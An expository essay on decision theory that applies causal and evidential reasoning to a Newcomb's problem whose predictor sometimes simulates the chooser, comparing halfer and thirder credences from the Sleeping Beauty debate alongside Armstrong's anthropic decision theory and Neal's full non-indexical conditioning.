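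The main accounts of personal identity hold that physical or psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time. Armstrong cites the philosopher Eric Olson for the physical account and Mark Johnston for the psychological one. The real participant's body doesn't develop out of the simulated chooser or her computer, and the real participant's later memories don't come from the simulated chooser's deliberation, even if they match it exactly. Both choosers are continuous with the person the predictor scanned, but they develop separately after the scan. A simulated chooser can therefore care about herself a minute from now, but not about the real participant, without contradicting herself.

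This is less certain if identity is psychological. Aaronson imagines a mountaineer who backs up her brain before a dangerous climb so that she can be restored if she dies. The restored person won't remember the climb. Someone who would still regard this as her own survival has little reason to treat the real participant as a stranger. In both cases, two lives share a past up to a scan, then one soon ends and the other goes on. Aaronson also asks whether destroying an unwanted backup would be murder, suicide or neither, but doesn't settle the question.

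Physical continuity is hard to apply to the simulated chooser, because she has no human body. Suppose she has always wanted money for "this body". If she means the body she remembers having, that is the real participant's body, and she should want the real participant to have the million. If she means the simulated body she seems to have now, she should be indifferent to whether the participant gets it. She never had to distinguish between the two before she was scanned, so her earlier preferences may not settle what she wants.

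Neal's charge of incoherence therefore seems to fail, but he doesn't need it at the usual stakes. Suppose a chooser gives a 1% credence to the view that the real participant's money would be her own, and otherwise wouldn't care about it. If she can weigh views about identity as she weighs ordinary possibilities, her c is 0.01, and one-boxing is better by $4,500 under CDT. To justify two-boxing, she would have to be more than 99.9% confident that the money wouldn't be hers, and few people have grounds for that much confidence about personal identity. With a $2,000 prize, however, she would need at least an even credence that the money would be hers to justify one-boxing, and many people who accept physical continuity wouldn't have that.

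Weighing the views in this way assumes that there is a right answer. Armstrong prefers to infer who counts as the same agent from what the agent wants. On his approach, a simulated chooser can count herself and the real participant as one agent if she cares about the participant as she cares about herself, but not if she cares only about herself. Neal's question about coherence then becomes a question about which preferences people would actually have.

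### Armstrong on selfish copies

Armstrong developed anthropic decision theory (ADT) to decide what copies of an agent should do without first assigning a probability to being any particular copy. His main example uses a fair coin. After heads, a machine creates one person, who is equally likely to be Sleeping Beauty or Snow White. After tails, it creates both, in identical rooms. They differ only in name. Each person created can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and the question is how much she should be willing to pay for it.

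Armstrong argues that how much the chooser should pay depends on what she cares about. If she wants the largest total benefit for everyone involved, she should pay up to £2/3, because two people profit if the coin lands tails. If she is selfish, the amount depends on how she defines selfishness. Suppose the price is X.

- If Sleeping Beauty is physically selfish, she cares only about Sleeping Beauty. There is a 1/4 chance that she alone exists and loses X, a 1/4 chance that Snow White exists in her place, which doesn't matter to her, and a 1/2 chance that both exist and she gains 1 − X. Her expected gain is 1/2 − 3X/4, so she should pay up to £2/3.
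- If she is psychologically selfish, she also counts the loss when Snow White exists in her place, because Snow White would then be psychologically identical to her. Her expected gain is 1/2 − X, and she should pay only up to £1/2.

Under both definitions, she doesn't care about the other person when both exist. In the simulation version of Newcomb's problem, the real and simulated choosers always both exist, so c is zero under either definition and CDT recommends two-boxing. The two kinds of selfishness can lead to different bets only when something like the coin toss determines how many people exist.

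ADT itself recommends a different choice from CDT. An ADT agent looks for a belief about how the agents' decisions are related that will come true if they all accept it. "We will choose alike" is such a belief, but "We will choose differently" is not, because identical agents who reason from it will still make the same choice. Armstrong's agent accepts a belief of the first sort and then does what is best for her given that it is true. For two self-centred choosers in Newcomb's problem, this favours one-boxing, which gets the real one $1,000,000 instead of $1,000 and leaves the simulated one no worse off. FDT also recommends one-boxing here, and Armstrong describes ADT as the anthropic version of FDT.

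A causal theorist will reply that neither chooser's act causes the other's. Armstrong expects a related objection to the principle he uses for selfish copies, which requires agents to make the same decision in any two situations that offer the same linked choices and payoffs. He accepts that the principle may seem to assume evidential reasoning, but answers that one could treat it as a deal that selfish agents would all want everyone to follow. The deal is less attractive in Newcomb's problem than in the coupon case, where both people can profit, because a simulated chooser gets nothing from it. By the time the real chooser decides, she has already received any benefit from the simulated one's cooperation, and she can gain another $1,000 by breaking the deal.

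Armstrong also thinks selfishness is unstable, because agents who can change their definition of it will want to. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a self-centred follower of CDT can foresee before the scan that she will leave with $1,000. If she could make herself care about her original by more than c = 0.001, the simulated chooser would inherit that concern, and both of them would take one box. She would then leave with $1,000,000, so by CDT's standards the change is worth $999,000. After the scan, the same change is worth nothing to a self-centred simulated chooser and costs the real participant $1,000.

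## A predictor who simulates you only some of the time

If the predictor always runs exactly one simulation, the chooser can divide her credence evenly between being the real participant and being the simulated one. It is harder to say how she should divide it if the predictor runs a simulation only sometimes, because she then doesn't know whether there is one chooser or two.

Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a fair coin. After heads, it fills the opaque box at random, with a 50% chance. After tails, it simulates the chooser and fills the box only if the simulated chooser takes one box. If the simulated chooser always makes the same choice as the real one, the prediction is certain to be right after tails and has a 50% chance of being right after heads, so the predictor is 75% accurate for both one-boxers and two-boxers. The expected payoff is $750,000 for a policy of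 one-boxing and $251,000 for a policy of two-boxing.

What CDT recommends depends on how likely the chooser thinks it is that she is simulated. She could be in any of three positions, and there are two main rules for dividing her credence between them:

| Coin | Who is choosing | Credence under halfing | Credence under thirding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | The real participant | 1/2 | 1/3 |
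| Tails | The real participant | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails | The simulated participant | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Halfing leaves the credence in heads at 1/2, on the grounds that the chooser was going to face the boxes at least once however the coin landed. It then splits the credence in tails between the two participants who exist if the coin lands tails. Thirding gives each position a credence in proportion to the expected number of choosers in it. Over many tosses, a third of all choosers are in each position, so each gets a credence of 1/3.

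If a simulated chooser wants the real one to get the money, CDT recommends one-boxing under both halfing and thirding. The expected value of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250 under halfing and by about $332,667 under thirding.

### Sleeping Beauty

The names of the two rules come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga described in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. They toss a fair coin, and if it lands tails, they give her a drug that makes her forget Monday, then wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the arrangement, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

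Elga's answer was 1/3. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, since the researchers could toss the coin after that awakening. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely. So Monday with heads, Monday with tails and Tuesday with tails must all have the same probability. David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer was 1/2. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so in his view waking gives her no new information about the coin.

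The occasional simulator has the same structure. The real participant corresponds to Beauty on Monday, who wakes however the coin lands, and the simulated one corresponds to Beauty on Tuesday. The simulated participant chooses before the real one, but the order makes no difference to either rule.

Neal argues for 1/3 partly by pointing out that a halfer who is told it is Monday should raise her probability for heads to 2/3, because it is certain to be Monday after heads but only half likely after tails. Neal finds this ridiculous, since she is then a well-rested person predicting the toss of a fair coin.

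The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if a chooser happens to learn that she is real. A halfer should then be 2/3 confident that the predictor filled the box at random. But if 1,000 real participants all learned this, the predictor would have simulated about 500 of them, yet each halfer would put the chance that it had simulated her at only 1/3. A thirder's credence that the box was filled at random would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, which matches the actual frequency. Some halfers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, avoid the problem by keeping Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2 both before and after she learns the day. Neal objects that this works only if she then changes which group of observers she counts herself among.

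Neal also imagines a Prince who sleeps in the same room and wakes on both days however the coin lands. If he finds Beauty awake, he should give heads a probability of 1/3, because on any given day she is twice as likely to be awake after tails as after heads. Beauty can talk to him and has the same information, so it is hard to see why she should disagree. A halfer must say either that two people can share all their information and still rationally disagree, or that the Prince's presence changes Beauty's answer.

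These arguments have not settled the debate, which Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, describes as heated and more than two decades old, with a number of positions besides 1/2 and 1/3. He offers a new argument for 1/3, in which Beauty has a lucid dream on each day, and claims that none of the halfers' previous strategies can answer it.

### How often the predictor has to simulate

Cooper and colleagues work out the credences for a fair coin. The following thresholds for other coins are not from their paper, but they need only a little algebra. Let t be the probability that the predictor runs a simulation. Otherwise, it fills the box at random as before. Its accuracy is

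R = t × 1 + (1 − t) × 1/2 = (1 + t)/2

The expected number of choosers is 1 + t, made up of one real participant and t simulated ones. Let s be the credence that the chooser is simulated. The two rules give

s = t ÷ (1 + t) with thirding

s = t ÷ 2 with halfing

At t = 1, when the predictor is certain to run exactly one simulation, halfing and thirding both give 1/2, so the chooser doesn't have to choose between them. In general, the two rules can differ only if the number of choosers is uncertain.

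With a prize M and a visible sum K, CDT recommends one-boxing if s × M > (1 − s) × K. Substituting the thirder's credence and multiplying by 1 + t gives

t × M > K

Since t = 2R − 1, this is the same as R > 1/2 + K/(2M), which is exactly the threshold for EDT in the standard problem. Substituting the halfer's credence gives

t > 2K ÷ (M + K)

or R > 1/2 + K/(M + K). CDT therefore demands a somewhat better predictor from a halfer:

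| Prize | Accuracy needed with thirding | Accuracy needed with halfing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000,000 | 0.5005 | 0.5010 |
| $100,000 | 0.505 | 0.510 |
| $10,000 | 0.550 | 0.591 |
| $2,000 | 0.750 | 0.833 |
| $1,500 | 0.833 | 0.900 |

At the usual stakes, the rules give different advice only if the predictor's accuracy is between 0.5005 and about 0.501. Measuring accuracy that precisely would take thousands of trials, so in practice the choice of rule doesn't matter. The difference between the rules' thresholds is largest when the prize is about 2.4 times the visible sum, and even then it is less than nine percentage points.

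A chooser who is certain that any simulation would be a zombie has zero credence that she is being simulated, so CDT favors two-boxing by the full $1,000, whatever t is. But when the prize is $1,000,000, she has to be very nearly certain that a simulation would be a zombie for CDT to recommend two-boxing, because it recommends one-boxing to anyone whose credence in being simulated is above one in 1,001.

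### A smaller prize

Suppose the prize is $1,500, the visible sum is still $1,000, and the predictor runs a simulation three times in four. It is then 87.5% accurate, which is between the two thresholds. CDT recommends one-boxing if s is above 0.4. Thirding gives s = 3/7, or about 0.43, and halfing gives s = 3/8, or 0.375:

| Rule | CDT's margin for one-boxing |
| --- | --- |
| Thirding | 3/7 × $1,500 − 4/7 × $1,000 = about $71 |
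| Halfing | 3/8 × $1,500 − 5/8 × $1,000 = −$62.50 |
| No credence in being simulated | −$1,000 |

A thirder should take one box and a halfer should take both. The optimal policy ex ante is to take one box, which has an expected payoff of 0.875 × $1,500 = $1,312.50, compared with 0.125 × $1,500 + $1,000 = $1,187.50 for taking both.

In this example, a halfer who follows CDT also treats two equally accurate predictors differently. Suppose another predictor always runs a simulation, but a careless assistant fills the box wrongly one time in eight. It is also 87.5% accurate, and each policy has the same expected payoff as before. Since there are always two choosers, a halfer gives a credence of 1/2 to being simulated. CDT's margin for one-boxing is then

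1/2 × (0.75 × $1,500 − $1,000) = $62.50

She should therefore take one box when the errors come from the assistant and both boxes when they come from skipped simulations. A thirder who follows CDT should take one box in both cases. Halfers can say that the two cases differ because they have different numbers of choosers, but this doesn't change the expected winnings of either policy.

### Why thirding suits causal decision theory

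To see where the halfer loses money, suppose 1,000 people face the predictor with the $1,500 prize and it simulates 750 of them, making 1,750 choices in all. Compared with two-boxing every time, one-boxing in the 750 simulations adds 750 × $1,500 = $1,125,000 to the participants' winnings, while one-boxing in the 1,000 real choices costs them 1,000 × $1,000 = $1,000,000. One-boxing every time therefore gains them $125,000, or about $71 per choice.

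This is the same as CDT's margin with thirding, and not by accident. CDT counts only what the present choice brings about. To match the value of a policy, its calculation has to include each choice made under that policy as often as the choice occurs. Thirding does this, because its credences are the expected numbers of choosers in each position divided by the expected total. Multiplying CDT's margin by 1 + t, the expected number of choices, gives

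(1 + t) × [t × M − K] ÷ (1 + t) = t × M − K

which is the difference between the expected payoffs of the two policies.

Halfing gives too little weight to cases where the predictor runs a simulation. After tails, the two one-boxers together gain M − K, so each one's act accounts for (M − K)/2 on average. After heads there is only one chooser, and her act accounts for the whole loss of K. A follower of CDT who halves therefore counts the whole loss but only half the gain.

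Cooper and colleagues trace the general result to the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, who showed in 1997 that the ex ante optimal policy is always compatible with CDT and thirding, provided that all the linked choices are made by exact copies of the chooser. In 2022 Oesterheld and Conitzer characterised the compatible policies more fully. A policy passes their test if no small shift towards any available act would raise its ex ante expected payoff. With the occasional simulator, suppose the chooser one-boxes with probability p. Her expected payoff is

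[t × p + (1 − t)/2] × M + (1 − p) × K

Raising p changes this at a constant rate of t × M − K. If that rate is positive, only one-boxing with certainty passes the test, and if it is negative, only two-boxing with certainty does. In more complicated problems, a policy can pass without being the best one, because small changes may make it worse even though a large change would improve it.

Betting on the coin in the Sleeping Beauty problem shows the same pattern. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a blog post, considers a bet that wins Beauty $60 after heads but loses her $80 in total after tails if she takes it at both awakenings. If she follows CDT and gives heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes, she counts only the $40 at stake in the present awakening. She values the bet at 1/2 × $60 − 1/2 × $40 = $10 and takes it. Suppose that on Sunday she also made an even bet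 of $70 on tails, which she considered fair. Together, the bets lose her $10 however the coin lands, which makes them a Dutch book. If she instead gives heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes, the bet is worth about −$7 to her under CDT, and she refuses it.

### Why thirding doesn't suit evidential decision theory

If Beauty follows EDT, she can refuse the bet without giving tails the extra weight that thirding gives it. Suppose her credence in heads is 1/2. She takes her present choice as evidence that she makes the same choice at the other awakening. By the same post's calculation, the bet is then worth 1/2 × $60 − 1/2 × $80 = −$10, so she refuses it.

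The same applies to Newcomb's problem. Write T for the chooser's credence that the predictor has run a simulation. If it has, the real and simulated participants choose alike, and one-boxing goes with a gain of M − K. If it hasn't, one-boxing only loses K. EDT's margin for one-boxing is therefore

T × (M − K) − (1 − T) × K = T × M − K

With halfing, T equals t, so EDT gives exactly the difference between the two policies. With thirding, T rises to 2t/(1 + t), because cases with a simulation contain two choosers. But EDT already accounts for the second chooser by treating the act as evidence about what she does, so thirding counts her twice.

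EDT and thirding together therefore recommend one-boxing too readily, because they lower the threshold to t > K/(2M − K). At the usual stakes, this lowers the required accuracy from 0.5005 to about 0.50025, which again hardly matters. But with the $1,500 prize, they recommend one-boxing once the predictor simulates you more than half the time, although one-boxing is the better policy only above two-thirds.

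The table compares the margins for one-boxing at two values of t, with the $1,500 prize:

| | t = 0.75 | t = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference between the policies | $125 | −$100 |
| CDT with thirding | $71 | −$62.50 |
| CDT with halfing | −$62.50 | −$250 |
| EDT with halfing | $125 | −$100 |
| EDT with thirding | $286 | $125 |

CDT with thirding and EDT with halfing recommend the better policy in both columns. The other two combinations each recommend the worse policy in one column, and they err in opposite directions. The philosopher Rachael Briggs argued for the same pairings in 2010, after comparing the bets that halfers and thirders would accept under each decision theory.

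However, halfing doesn't protect followers of EDT from every Dutch book. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2015 paper in which Conitzer presents one against Sleeping Beauties who follow EDT, whether they are halfers or thirders. It uses a variant where Beauty's choice is evidence about what she would do in a differently coloured room. The pairing is therefore a good guide to problems like the occasional simulator, where all the choosers have the same information, but not to every problem about self-locating belief.

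### Choosing beliefs for the acts they recommend

A halfer can accept all these calculations and still reject thirding. Credences are supposed to reflect evidence, and the fact that a credence would lead CDT to a profitable policy is not evidence about whether the predictor ran a simulation. On this view, if CDT does badly with the correct credences, the fault is in CDT. Similarly, a gambler who loses because he miscalculates odds should learn to calculate them, not adopt false beliefs about the dice that happen to cancel out his mistakes.

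The halfer can add that the argument from good results favours thirding over halfing only if one already accepts CDT. Neal considers a bet, offered to Beauty at every awakening, that wins her $2 after tails and loses her $3 after heads. A thirder values it at 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, or about 33 cents, and accepts. Neal points out that she will come out ahead if the experiment is repeated many times, and that on Sunday she would want herself to accept, and he takes this as support for thirding. But the bet is a problem only for halfers who follow CDT. A halfer who follows EDT also accepts it, since she expects to win $4 in total after tails and so values the bet at 1/2 × $4 − 1/2 × $3 = 50 cents.

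Even those halfers can reply that CDT was never meant to recommend the ex ante optimal policy. It already recommends two-boxing to a chooser who is certain that she is real, although one-boxers do better on average. Someone who can accept losing several hundred thousand dollars in that case should be able to accept losing $125 in this one.

Cooper and colleagues openly look for beliefs that would justify good policies, but they require a theory of self-locating belief to give the same credences whatever the payoffs are. Thirding meets this requirement. At t = 0.75, a thirder has a credence of 3/7 that she is being simulated, whether the prize is $1,500 or $1,000,000, so she can't adjust her beliefs to suit the money. This answers the charge of wishful thinking in individual cases, but a rule that ignores the payoffs can still give credences that the evidence doesn't support.

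The halfer therefore seems right that thirding's fit with CDT is not a reason to believe that one is probably simulated. The case for thirding has to rest on arguments like Elga's and the Prince's. If those arguments succeed, followers of CDT get the better policy here without having chosen their beliefs for that purpose.

Halfing also has trouble with irrelevant evidence, as Briggs points out. Suppose the predictor puts a red or a blue picture on the wall of the real room at random, and if it runs a simulation, uses the other colour there. With a fair coin, there are four equally likely cases at the start:

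- heads, with a red picture in the real room
- heads, with a blue picture in the real room
- tails, with red in the real room and blue in the simulation
- tails, with blue in the real room and red in the simulation

A chooser who sees red can rule out only the second case. If she divides her credence equally among the rest, her credence in heads falls to 1/3. Seeing blue would have the same effect, so she could have foreseen before looking that she would end up with the thirder's credence, even though the picture has nothing to do with the coin. Some halfers reject this way of updating, but they then need another account of what she learns from the picture.

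### Neal's full non-indexical conditioning

Neal's general principle, full non-indexical conditioning, treats such details as important. A person should take into account everything she knows, including every memory and passing sensation, but only as evidence that *someone* with exactly those memories and sensations exists. She leaves out the fact that this someone is herself. Neal prefers this to reasoning as if one were a random member of some group, because the answer one gets that way often depends on which group one picks.

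In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the principle gives heads a probability of 1/3. Beauty's two awakenings would never be exactly alike. A fly might crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday, and her heart rate would differ a little. She is therefore about twice as likely to have precisely her present experiences at some point if the coin lands tails and she wakes twice, which makes tails twice as likely as heads.

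Applied to the occasional simulator, the principle gives an answer that depends on how exact the simulation is. Let q be the probability that the simulated chooser's experiences match the real one's in every detail, given what the real one experiences. If q is close to 0, a simulation provides a second chance for the chooser's present experiences to occur, and the result is the same as with thirding. If q is 1, the simulation only repeats experiences that would have occurred anyway. Its existence is then no more likely given those experiences, and the result is the same as with halfing. In general, if the coin is fair and she then divides her credence for tails evenly between the two participants, her credence in being simulated is

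s = (2 − q) ÷ (6 − 2q)

which falls from 1/3 at q = 0 to 1/4 at q = 1.

For human participants, q should be very small. Neal expects even the best simulation of a person to be inexact, and a single difference in the timing of a thought would make the experiences distinct. So the principle supports thirding for humans. For a computer program that runs twice in identical surroundings, q could be exactly 1.

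Oddly, a more faithful simulation makes the chooser less confident that she is simulated, and it can also change what she should do. With the $1,500 prize and t = 0.75, CDT recommends one-boxing only if q is below 2/3. Above that, it recommends two-boxing, although the policy of one-boxing is still worth $125 more. So on Neal's principle, CDT recommends the better policy here only because the simulation is imperfect in ways that need not affect anyone's choice.
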